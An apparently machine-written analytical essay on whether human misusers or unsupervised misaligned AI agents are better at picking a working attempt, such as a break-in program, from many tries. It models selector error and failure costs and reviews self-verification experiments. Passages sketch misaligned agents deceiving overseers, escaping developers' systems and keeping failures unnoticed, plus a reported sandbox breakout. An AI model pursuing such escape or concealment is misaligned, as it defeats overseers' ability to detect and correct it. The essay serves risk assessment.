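# Human operators and autonomous AI agents as judges of which attempts succeed

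## Who decides that an attempt has worked

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give a different output each time they get the same task. A model that usually fails at a task may therefore succeed occasionally, and running it many times is a cheap way to get a success that it can't produce reliably. People who assess the dangers of AI must account for this because some tasks are harmful, such as writing a program that breaks into a computer. But a rare success is of little use to anyone who can't tell it from the failures.

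Suppose that a model writes a working break-in program about once in a hundred tries. A criminal runs it a hundred times, tries out the programs on a spare computer, deletes the ones that do nothing and keeps the one that works. Now take the same model running as an agent, which means that it carries out a long task by itself, issuing commands and reading what comes back. This agent pursues some harmful aim, and no person stands behind it. It can write a hundred programs too. But it must find the good one itself, and if it can't, the other ninety-nine tries have gained it nothing. (It could of course do what the criminal did and try the programs out, provided it has a spare computer. A good deal turns on that proviso.)

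Safety testers face this question when they decide how many tries to give a model. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) objects that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only one try on their tests of AI research skill, although real users often get many tries or can easily pick the best of several outputs. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model managed it at least once in ten tries, partly because it expected that somebody could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. That reason applies no matter who picks the output, while the argument about picking the best output applies only if somebody is able to pick it. The guide *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends many tries where they are relevant to the "threat model", the account of who would do the harm and how.

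### Misuse and autonomous misalignment

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, adds that the user gives the harmful instruction intentionally and against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets help with attacks on critical infrastructure. The paper defines misalignment as the AI system itself knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. It uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias that works like an instinct and even a case where training has left the system sincerely convinced that a harmful action is good.

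Below, "autonomous misalignment" means that an AI system does harm in pursuit of an aim that neither its developers nor its users intended, without any person directing it towards that harm. This is narrower than DeepMind's sense of misalignment, which includes many cases where a person receives the system's output. In one example from Shah and colleagues, a system gives its overseers confident answers it knows to be wrong, and somebody reads those answers and decides whether to use them. Cases where nobody does this are more difficult for the agent.

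Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, sorted AI disasters by who wanted the bad outcome: the people involved (misuse), the AI (misalignment), or nobody in power (accident). She doubted that these categories help much with particular scenarios. Her example is business-strategy software that makes money for many companies while slowly gathering resources and influence of its own. The companies get what they want in ways that harm things they don't own or care about, and the case is hard to classify.

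A related term, loss of control, describes a result, whatever its cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment makes such scenarios more likely, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people can also cause them deliberately by releasing highly agentic systems.

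One reason to compare the two risks is that work to reduce one can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse*, argue that many current techniques for making AI follow its developers' goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an obedient system is also more useful to a bad user. If an unreliable model is much more dangerous in a criminal's hands than on its own, that affects which risk deserves attention first.

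### Attempts, selectors and checks

An attempt is one complete run of a model or agent at a task. An agent may issue hundreds of commands in one run, and noticing and correcting a wrong one does not start a second attempt. *VRL-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, counts attempts the same way. It gives each agent a fixed budget of complete trials and reports the number of model calls separately. The agent can't return to a saved point and try another branch, and it stops at its first success. The test therefore decides whether an attempt has worked, which an agent outside a test might have to decide alone.

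The success rate, *p*, is the share of attempts that achieve the goal. Coverage is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. Researchers usually write it pass@k; *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), on agents that carry out simulated break-ins, counts a challenge towards pass@k if any of the *k* passes solved it. When attempts are independent of one another,

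coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1% and *k* at 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The criminal in the example was therefore a little lucky, since a hundred attempts would produce no working program about 37% of the time. Assuming that the attempts are independent is also generous, because a model that misinterprets a task may do so every time.

The selector decides which attempt worked and should be used. It may be a person, the AI itself or an ordinary program. Its accuracy is described by two numbers, the true acceptance rate, *t*, which is the share of correct attempts it accepts, and the false acceptance rate, *f*, which is the share of wrong attempts it accepts. Both are needed because a selector that accepts everything has a *t* of 100% but is useless, since its *f* is also 100%. When correct attempts are rare, even a modest *f* can let through more wrong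 attempts than correct ones. For example, if only one program in a hundred is correct, a selector with an *f* of 10% accepts about ten wrong programs. Together with *p*, the share of attempts that are correct, the two rates determine the chance that an accepted attempt really worked.

Research on how people use machine advice has terms for much of this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes *appropriate reliance* as accepting correct output and overriding incorrect output case by case, instead of trusting or distrusting the system wholesale. This means a high *t* and a low *f*. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses *overreliance* for the failure in which a person accepts an incorrect output. A person prone to overreliance has a high *f*.

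The selection gap is the difference between coverage and the success rate of the chosen attempts. A perfect selector has no gap. A selector that picks at random from the hundred programs gets a working one 1% of the time, so its gap is about 62 percentage points.

In self-verification, a model or agent judges whether its own output is correct. This can lead to false success, where the agent reports that it has finished a task when it has not. An external check is a signal from outside the model that shows whether an attempt worked. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives the examples of compiling and running code, putting a mathematical proof through a proof assistant such as Lean (software that checks every step), and clicking on a web address to see whether the page exists. A successful login and a program's crash report are also external checks.

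Attempts also differ in the consequences of failure. A private attempt is one whose failure its maker can throw away unseen. A live attempt has effects in the world when it fails, such as tripping an alarm, locking an account or destroying the thing the attacker was after. Computer security has long had a similar distinction for passwords. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates an online guessing attack, in which the attacker repeatedly tries to log on, from an offline attack, in which the attacker obtains data, for instance by stealing security files, and works on it in a system of their own choosing. NIST requires services to limit the number of failed logins. That limit doesn't apply to someone working on a stolen file, so NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, from an older edition of the guidelines, notes that a password would have to be considerably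 longer to withstand offline attack. The attacker has a good external check in both cases, since they can tell when a guess is right, so the two attacks differ only in the consequences of wrong guesses.

### The conjecture

The conjecture is that a human misuser is more likely than an unsupervised agent with the same success rate *p* and number of attempts *k* to end up using an attempt that works, because the agent is worse at selecting one. Since *p* is held equal, this comparison leaves out other ways a person can help, such as giving clearer instructions or repairing a program that nearly works.

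Blind choice and perfect choice set the limits. In the example they are 1% and 63%, and both selectors must fall somewhere between, unless one of them does worse than chance. A version of the conjecture on which the person merely does somewhat better would be easy to believe and would change little. The version that matters for safety puts the person near 63% and the agent not far above 1%, so that a hundred attempts transform the danger from misuse and hardly touch the danger from the agent. It needs four assumptions:

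1. The person can recognise a success.
2. The AI can't recognise one by its own judgement.
3. The AI has no external check to make up for this.
4. Acting on a wrong choice is costly.

The conjecture fails if any one of these conditions fails. A misuser who can't recognise success has no advantage over the agent, and the agent also catches up if it can judge its own work or run a test that identifies success. If a wrong choice has no consequences, the agent doesn't need to choose. It can use all hundred attempts, one after another, and get the full benefit of coverage without ever knowing which one worked. For example, a swindler who sends a hundred fraudulent emails doesn't need to know beforehand which ones will fool their readers.

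All four are empirical claims, and whether they are true varies from task to task. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, shows how much easier some tasks are to check than others. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in moments. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. A new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) concludes that unreliable AI is acceptable where checking a solution is far easier than producing it. That conclusion holds whether or not the user's intentions are good.

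Easy checking helps the misuser more than the agent only if the checking is easy for people but not for the agent. Sometimes this is so, because a person may have expertise that the model lacks, a laboratory, or a direct view of the machine that was supposed to stop. But Wei also observes that preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a competition problem and a good set of test cases does for code. An agent that has the key or the tests can use them to select attempts just as well as a person can. Human judges don't always select well, either. *Autonomous Research Agents* points to people who see only a program's visible output when the fault lies in its internal workings, where many different faults can produce similar output.

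The harm done by a wrong choice varies as much. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by trial and error, says that a web agent must practise on a copy of a site, with no irreversible actions, and never on the live one. The advice is for honest developers, but it applies to anyone who wants to fail safely. An agent that can build a faithful copy of its target can make its attempts in private, though a program that works on the copy may still fail on the original. A misaligned agent that fails in the open also risks being discovered and shut down. Shah and colleagues would treat an AI system as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access for this sort of reason. They would also monitor users and restrict those who often set off the monitors. A criminal who uses an AI company's servers to make a hundred attempts therefore hides them from the victim, but perhaps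 not from the company.

### Cases between the two ends

Misuse and misalignment are defined by whose aim the harm serves, but the conjecture concerns who selects among the attempts, which may be a different party. A person who tells an agent to make a hundred break-in programs and use the best one has committed misuse, but must rely on the AI's judgement of which is best. Shah and colleagues, who say their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. Such a system might rely on that person's judgement of what works.

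A person can read a hundred programs in an afternoon but cannot read a hundred thousand, so people have reason to delegate the choosing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes this point about software companies, where review capacity does not grow just because a fleet of agents can produce more code. A misuser faces the same limit, and at large *k* will want a program or another model to do at least the first round of sifting. Much of the human advantage then depends on how good the sifter is.

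*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the two ends of this range in legitimate work. In what it calls augmentation, a person reviews, edits and approves the output before it takes effect, so moderate reliability may be enough. In automation, the agent's output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when no one reviews its output.

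An agent working alone can still sometimes get feedback. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) notes that agents without enough evidence about whether their software works can run targeted experiments to get more, though it favors having people judge the outcomes once the software is in use. An agent that attacks a computer gets simple feedback, because it either gets in or doesn't. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes this as a case in which dangerous capability and misalignment converged.

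## What repeated attempts are worth when the selector makes mistakes

Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* for *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*. If *p* is 1%, coverage is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred and over 99.99% for a thousand. An agent that makes enough attempts can therefore be nearly certain that at least one succeeded, but whether it uses that success depends on the selector.

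### How often an accepted attempt is correct

Suppose that a selector accepts 90% of correct attempts (*t*) and 5% of wrong ones (*f*), which sounds respectable. Out of 10,000 attempts at a success rate of 1%, 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. The selector accepts 90 of the correct ones and 495 of the wrong ones. Only 90 of its 585 accepted attempts work, or 15%. In general,

probability that an accepted attempt is correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

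The number of attempts, *k*, doesn't appear in this formula. Ten times as many attempts bring ten times as many correct acceptances and ten times as many wrong ones, and the proportion stays where it was. More attempts only raise the chance that the selector accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the overall chance of success is the product of the two:

chance of using a correct attempt = *pt*/*s* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*), where *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

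Here *s* is the share of all attempts that the selector accepts. As *k* grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and success levels off at *pt*/*s*, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. The result is the same whether the selector uses the first attempt it accepts or a random one of those it accepts.

For a hundred attempts with *p* at 1% and *t* at 90%, coverage is 63.4% and the rest depends on *f*:

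| False acceptance rate *f* | An accepted attempt is correct | Selector accepts at least one | Selector uses a correct attempt | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.4% | 99.8% | 15.3% | 48.0 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 85.2% | 40.6% | 22.8 |
| 0.1% | 90.1% | 63.4% | 57.1% | 6.3 |
| 0 | 100% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 3.9 |

(Even the selector in the last row falls a little short of coverage, because it throws away one correct attempt in ten.)

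At an *f* of 5%, the selector accepts an average of 5.5 wrong attempts before the first right one. Improving *t* hardly helps, because even if the selector recognised every correct attempt, only 17% of the attempts it accepted would be right. The false acceptance rate has to fall, and by more when success is rarer. An accepted attempt is more likely right than wrong only if *f* is below roughly *p* times *t*, which is 0.9% in this example. For a task where the model succeeds once in ten thousand attempts, *f* would have to be below about 0.009%.

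Mistakes in selection matter less when there are few attempts. With ten attempts, coverage is 9.6%, and the selector with an *f* of 5% uses a correct attempt 7.0% of the time, which is most of the maximum possible. With a thousand attempts, coverage is almost complete, but the same selector uses a correct attempt only 15.4% of the time.

Extra attempts can still help indirectly, because they make a strict selector practical. Suppose a selector accepts only 10% of correct attempts and 0.01% of wrong ones. The attempts it accepts are correct 91% of the time. With a hundred attempts, it usually accepts none and uses a correct one less than 10% of the time, which is worse than the lax selector. With a thousand, it uses a correct one 61% of the time. So an agent that can easily make many attempts can miss most of its successes, as long as there is some kind of success it almost never confuses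 with a failure.

Many systems score every attempt and use the one with the highest score, so the score needed to be chosen rises as attempts accumulate. Iyengar shows that the success rate then converges to the selector's accuracy on the very highest-scoring attempts, which can be better or worse than its accuracy on everything it would accept. If the selector scores a few wrong attempts above every correct one, a system that makes enough attempts will eventually produce one of them and choose it.

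A selector's *f* can also vary with the model whose attempts it judges. On three collections of programming problems, Iyengar found that *f* rose with the capability of the model that wrote the programs. For selectors that give scores, Iyengar attributes this rise to where the pass mark is set, so resetting the mark may help. But a selector with an acceptable *f* on one model's failures may need retesting on the next model's failures.

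### What a wrong choice costs

So far the agent could run only one accepted program, but often it can run more. If failed attempts do no harm, it can run every program that its selector accepts, about six out of the hundred, until one succeeds. It then succeeds whenever the selector has accepted at least one correct program, which happens 59.5% of the time whatever *f* is. Without a selector, it could run all hundred and succeed 63.4% of the time, so the selector's only benefit is that the agent runs fewer programs.

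At the other extreme, the first failure ends the venture, and the 15.3% in the table is all that the agent gets.

Let *d* be the chance that any one failure ends the venture. An agent that works through its accepted attempts in order, with no limit on their number, eventually succeeds with probability

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*fd*)

This is the acceptance formula with *f* multiplied by *d*. Making failure half as dangerous is worth exactly as much to the agent as making its selector half as gullible, and the same is true when the number of attempts is limited. For a hundred attempts at a success rate of 1%, the chances of success are:

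| Chance *d* that one failure ends the venture | No selection, uses every attempt | Selector with *t* = 90%, *f* = 5% | Selector with *t* = 90%, *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 15.3% | 57.1% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 48.7% | 59.3% |
| 1% | 43.5% | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| 0 | 63.4% | 59.5% | 59.5% |

If the column for an *f* of 5% stands for an agent and the column for 0.1% for an expert criminal, the criminal is almost four times as likely to succeed when a single failure is fatal. When one failure in ten is fatal, the criminal's lead is about ten points. When one in a hundred is, there is practically no lead left, and even an agent with no judgement at all succeeds 44% of the time. (The values of *f* are invented. What they really are for models and for people is a matter for experiment.)

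So a weak selector is a severe handicap only where failures are quite dangerous. This is a narrower claim than the conjecture may have suggested, and it makes *d* as important to measure as *f*. Defenders can use this, because although they can't make an agent's judgement worse, they can often make its failures easier to notice.

Treating *d* as constant is a simplification. A failed break-in may alert the target, which lowers the success rate of later attempts, or the agent may learn what to fix from an error message. Attempts also take time and money, and when success is rare, achieving it may take too much of either even if nobody notices the failures.

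### Several stages in a row

In a serious break-in, the agent may need to enter a network, obtain an administrator's password, find the data, copy it out and remove the traces. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time at each of these five stages, it gets through all five with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. If it chooses correctly 15% of the time and can't try again, its chance is below one in ten thousand. A sixfold difference between two selectors at each stage becomes a more than 7,000-fold difference over all five.

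Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* that if the chance of a wrong choice at each step is at most ε, whatever happened in earlier steps, then the chance of going wrong anywhere in *L* steps is at most *L* times ε. An error rate of 2% per stage therefore guarantees that an agent finishes five stages at least 90% of the time. For a hundred stages, the same guarantee needs an error rate of at most 0.1%.

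An agent needs far fewer attempts if it can detect failure at each stage rather than only at the end of the chain. Suppose a chain has five stages, an attempt at any stage works half the time, and failures are harmless. If the agent sees the result of each stage before going on, it needs two attempts per stage on average, or ten altogether. If it sees only whether the whole chain worked, it needs 32 complete runs on average, or 160 attempts. Sunkaraneni and colleagues draw a related distinction between a check on finished work and a check that helps in choosing the next step. Computer intrusion is comparatively easy to check stage by stage, because many stages have an obvious result, such as a password that works.

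### Why voting can't rescue a rare success

The usual way to get a reliable answer from an unreliable process is to repeat it and take the majority answer. If a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly two-thirds of the time, the majority of three answers is right 74% of the time, the majority of eleven 88%, and the majority of 101 more than 99.9%. Accuracy rises because right answers outnumber wrong ones in the long run, and a larger sample is more likely to reflect this.

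When most of a model's attempts are wrong, taking a majority vote over more of them makes the result less likely to be right. If the model is right one-third of the time, a majority vote is right 26% of the time with three attempts, 12% with eleven, and less than 0.1% with 101. If the model is right 1% of the time, a vote among three attempts cuts the success rate to 0.03%.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority of the votes, only more votes than each of the others. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, so its accuracy over a set of problems converges on the share of problems for which that answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. The vote has usually settled within a few dozen samples, and beyond that point accuracy can fall, because the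 right answer to a hard problem sometimes wins by luck in a small sample but almost never in a large one. The selection gap, which Bay and Yearick call the identifiability gap, can become very wide. Iyengar reports that the accuracy of voting among the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, stays near 43% on the mathematics problems of the MATH benchmark, while coverage reaches 98%.

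An answer that appears 1% of the time can win such a vote only if the wrong answers are spread over at least a hundred alternatives, each appearing less than 1% of the time. With the break-in programs, the agent would have almost no matching answers to count, because a hundred programs will be a hundred different texts. The agent could group them by what they do, but the largest group would probably consist of programs that do nothing useful.

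### Attempts that fail together

Assuming that attempts are independent can greatly overstate coverage. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time on half its targets and never on the other half, for an average success rate of 1%. A hundred attempts per target then give an average coverage of 43%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. Bay and Yearick prove that the textbook formula, applied to an average success rate, always gives an upper bound on coverage, and that coverage falls further below this bound as the differences in difficulty grow.

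Repeated attempts solve far fewer problems when difficulty varies. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculates from the measured success rates that ten attempts solve 61%. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helps less than one might hope, because the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on the same problems correlate at 0.80.

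Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem once they allowed for its difficulty. An agent with one fixed target can therefore use the simple formula, as long as it puts in the success rate for that target. But it usually won't know whether that rate is 2% or zero. Even after a hundred failures, it can't easily tell bad luck from a task it will never manage. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call such a task a blind spot, and no selector can help with it.

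Varied difficulty also changes how quickly repeated attempts reduce failures. For a single task with a fixed success rate *p*, each additional attempt multiplies the chance of no success by the same factor, so that chance shrinks exponentially. Across tasks of very different difficulty, the easy ones are soon solved and the hard ones remain. Bay and Yearick show that when success rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), the share of unsolved tasks eventually shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts, *k*^−α. If α is 0.3, for example, halving that share takes ten times as many attempts.

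Correlation between attempts also limits what testers can learn from repetition. Bay and Yearick account for this with a correction from survey research, where several people in one household give a pollster less information than the same number of strangers. If the outcomes of two attempts at the same problem have a correlation of ρ, then *n* attempts give as much information about the model's average success rate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. This effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.1, a thousand attempts at one problem are equivalent to about ten independent ones, so an evaluator who wants to estimate that rate should add problems, not just repetitions.

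### Judges that err together

An agent with an *f* of 5% might try to improve on it by checking each attempt more than once. If its judgements were independent, and it accepted only attempts it had approved twice, it would accept 81% of correct attempts and 0.25% of wrong ones. Of the attempts it accepted, 77% would be correct, up from 15% with one check. With three checks, the figure would be 98%. Each additional check would divide the ratio of wrong to correct acceptances by 18, but the agent would also reject a few more correct attempts.

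But a model that an argument has fooled once is likely to be fooled by it again. If 1% of all wrong attempts fool the agent at every look, its *f* can't drop below 1%, and more looks can't make much more than half of its accepted attempts right. Asking other models may not help enough either. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If the eight judges had tossed coins, only 14% of wrong answers would have fooled six or more of them.

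Taking a majority of judgements can make the selector worse. Suppose that 6% of wrong attempts are plausible enough to be approved four times out of five, that the rest are never approved, and that every correct attempt is approved nine times out of ten. With one judgement per attempt, an accepted attempt is right 16% of the time. With a majority of very many judgements, the selector accepts all the correct attempts but also all the plausible wrong ones, and the figure drops to 14%. According to Iyengar, extra judgements lower the precision ceiling exactly when they multiply *f*, the share of wrong attempts accepted, by a larger factor than *t*, the share of correct attempts accepted. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so one can't assume that extra judgements help or that they hurt.

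### Coverage without recognition

A model can be good enough to produce a correct attempt without having any ability to recognise it, as Sunkaraneni and colleagues show with a simple construction. Exactly one wire in a panel of a hundred sets off an alarm, and an agent proposes wires at random. Its proposals are good 99% of the time, but it would make the same proposals whichever wire was the bad one, so a thousand more of them contain no information about which to avoid. A selector that knows nothing else may beat chance for some positions of the bad wire, but not for all of them. By contrast, a thief who tries combinations on a safe at random is nearly always wrong, but this hardly matters because the door opens when the combination is right.

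The construction proves only that coverage and recognition can come apart. Real tasks usually offer some clue, and the same authors show how little may be enough. Suppose that when the selector compares a good attempt with a bad one, it prefers the good one with probability at least ½ + σ, where σ may be small. Let it compare every pair among *k* attempts *r* times and choose the attempt that wins the most pairs. If the pool contains a good attempt, the chance that the selector misses it is at most

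*k*² × e^(−2*r*σ²)

The bound on the chance of a bad choice shrinks exponentially with *r*, the number of votes on each pair, however rare the good attempt is. If an agent prefers the better of two programs 60% of the time, so that σ is 0.1, and chooses from a pool of 100, the bound requires 577 votes on each of the 4,950 pairs for a 90% chance of a good choice. That is nearly three million comparisons, but the bound is conservative, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues reduce the work by first discarding attempts that a separate critic rejects.

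The theorem is the best reason to think that an agent that judges its own work poorly can become a better judge, but its assumptions are its weakest point. The repeated votes have to be independent, and the agent has to be better than chance on *every* pair of a good and a bad attempt. If the agent consistently prefers even one bad program to the good one, the method fails, and additional votes make the wrong choice more certain.

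The method worked well on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software and hidden tests check the repair. One attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks. Eight attempts had a coverage of 79.0%, and the selector reached 76.4% without seeing the hidden tests. But success was common here, which makes an accepted attempt more likely to be correct. With the *t* of 90% and *f* of 5% from the first example, an accepted attempt would be correct 97% of the time if *p* were 67%, but only 15% of the time if *p* were 1%. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would find one working program in a hundred.

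The information available to the selector also matters. Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave the selector access to the surrounding code while keeping the pool of repairs, generated by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, the same. The selector's σ rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 24% to 40%. An agent inside a computer system can often look up such information itself.

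### Can an unreliable agent check its way to reliability?

Holden Karnofsky and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued about much of this in 2023, before most of these results existed. Their exchange took place in the comments on Karnofsky's (2023) *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, which offered a collection of useful measures rather than a single plan for avoiding catastrophe. Barak objected that AI systems were too unreliable to be very good at deceiving people. He pointed out that GPT-4 could do amazing things but still made mistakes when multiplying fairly small numbers. If developers couldn't make AI perfect at the tasks they had built it for, he saw no reason to expect near-perfect deception. Karnofsky agreed about the systems of the day but expected reliability to improve, partly because companies would want it to.

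Barak answered by comparing neural networks with randomised algorithms. If a randomised algorithm gives the right answer two-thirds of the time, running it repeatedly and taking a majority vote shrinks the error exponentially with the number of runs. Each tenfold reduction in error then takes about the same amount of additional computing, which is how some fields of engineering reach 99.999% reliability. When developers of neural networks multiplied the computing by *k*, however, errors fell only as *k*^−α, with α below 1. If α is one half, a tenfold reduction in error takes a hundred times the computing. Barak therefore expected AI to do things ten or a hundred times more impressive before it did its existing tasks with 99.9% reliability.

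Karnofsky replied that AI systems might learn to judge how reliable their own thoughts were and put more effort into whatever was both uncertain and important. They could approach a question from several angles and set up procedures to catch errors. In his view, people are also quite unreliable, but they achieve high reliability by consulting one another and following systems. An AI with low basic reliability might do the same, for deception as much as for any other task.

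Barak accepted that systems would adjust their effort to the stakes, although ChatGPT at the time spent the same amount of computing on a joke as on medical advice. That has since changed, and Bay and Yearick describe longer reasoning as one of the two main ways to make a model stronger after training. But Barak knew of no method that would make errors fall exponentially as this effort increased.

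With a good external check, repeated attempts can make a rare success reliable. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, about 460 attempts bring the chance of having no success down to 1%, and some 230 more bring it down to 0.1%. Barak's comparison uses an algorithm that is right more often than not because a majority vote needs one, but a check can pick out a success even when most attempts fail. Without a check, Karnofsky's proposal depends on the agent's judgements having different faults. People who consult a colleague benefit from that colleague's different education and habits. An agent that consults a copy of itself benefits much less, and the eight judges on MATH-500 suggest that even a different model may make the same mistakes. On that evidence, Barak's pessimism looks justified for tasks where the agent has only its own opinion, and too strong for tasks where it can run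 a test.

They also disagreed about how reliable a deceptive system would need to be. Barak thought the extra effort might itself be observable, and that a 99.9% chance of not getting caught would take a very noticeable amount of it. Karnofsky pointed out that people successfully go undercover and carry out coups, mostly by following simple rules, such as being nice except in the unusual situation where hostility would work well. They don't have to be perfect, because much of what they do is ambiguous. An AI might have even more room for error if its overseers blamed "weird little incidents" on bugs. In that case it would survive most failures, and *d* would be low even for an agent that people were watching.

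## Experiments in which models choose among their own answers

Researchers measure the selection gap by having a model answer each question many times and then selecting one of the answers without using the answer key. They select it by a vote, with another model that scores answers, or by having the model itself choose. An agent working alone could use any of these methods, so the experiments test the conjecture's second assumption, that an AI can't recognise a success by its own judgement. Most of the experiments use competition mathematics, programming exercises or exam questions, where it is easy to check whether the selected answer is correct.

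### Results from 2022 to 2024

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early test of self-verification at Anthropic. A model answered a question, then saw the question again with its own answer attached and had to label the answer true or false. The probability it gave to "true" was taken as its confidence. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and short Python programs. When the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, gave "true" a probability above 50%, its answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Keeping only the answers that passed this threshold improved accuracy more for larger models than for smaller ones.

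Models already had some ability to recognise their own successes in 2022. But models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from small models than when they came from large ones, and they tended to rate their own answers as too plausible. Models judged short answers much better if they saw five of their own answers before judging one of them, but the benefit was smaller for programs and worked solutions.

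Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used far more attempts, drawing 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 problems in the MATH benchmark. They compared three selectors: a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the selector that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. A good enough reward model could have picked out the rare right answers that voting misses.

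Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier problems, from the GSM8K benchmark, and judged more than 90% of it sound. Correct answers therefore usually contained sound reasoning for a selection method to find, even on problems that the model rarely got right.

Repeated attempts helped much more when software checked the results. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. However, the benchmark's own tests identified the successful attempts, so the 56% is coverage, the share of faults that at least one attempt fixed. A programmer would need equally good tests to get the same benefit.

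Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when the tests are incomplete. They let models retry short programming tasks until a program passed the tests that come with two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and then ran the passing programs through much larger sets of tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that turned out to be wrong. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. (This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that *f* rises with capability. A strong model's wrong programs pass more often, but it also writes many more correct ones, so a program that passes is still more likely to be correct.)

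Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost up to eight points, and giving up scored zero. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that passes on the fiftieth attempt is more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first. When the penalty for a mistake exceeded the reward for a success, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero. Most of the mistakes came from tasks with poor tests.

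### The gap in 2026

Models have improved greatly since then, but a perfect selector would still help them. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of work at a computer's command line. GPT-6 Astra's coverage with five attempts is 13.0 points above its success rate with one, and Claude Fable 5.1's is 20.9 points above.

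In their own experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on competition mathematics, programming and puzzles. Each model gave 128 answers per question and then judged them. The researchers shuffled the answers into groups of four, had the model score each group together, repeated this with new groups, and chose the answer with the highest average score. This beat the best older method by 2 to 7 points on mathematics and puzzles, but accuracy still levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage.

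To find out why more judging didn't help, they looked at pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Let *m* be the chance that the model scores the wrong answer at least as high as the right one. Then

*m* = *m*² + *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term, the squared bias, is large only when the model makes the mistake consistently. The second, the variance, is zero when the model always ranks the pair the same way, rightly or wrongly, and grows as its rankings become less consistent. With more judging, the variance kept shrinking, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the remaining error. For some pairs, the model consistently picks the wrong answer. The theorem by Sunkaraneni and colleagues on repeated comparisons assumes that this does not happen.

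The pattern also held for a much stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own runs on command-line tasks by comparing summaries of them, and it levelled off about 9 points below coverage. (A summary may leave out the detail that gives a failure away, so part of this gap may come from what the model got to see.)

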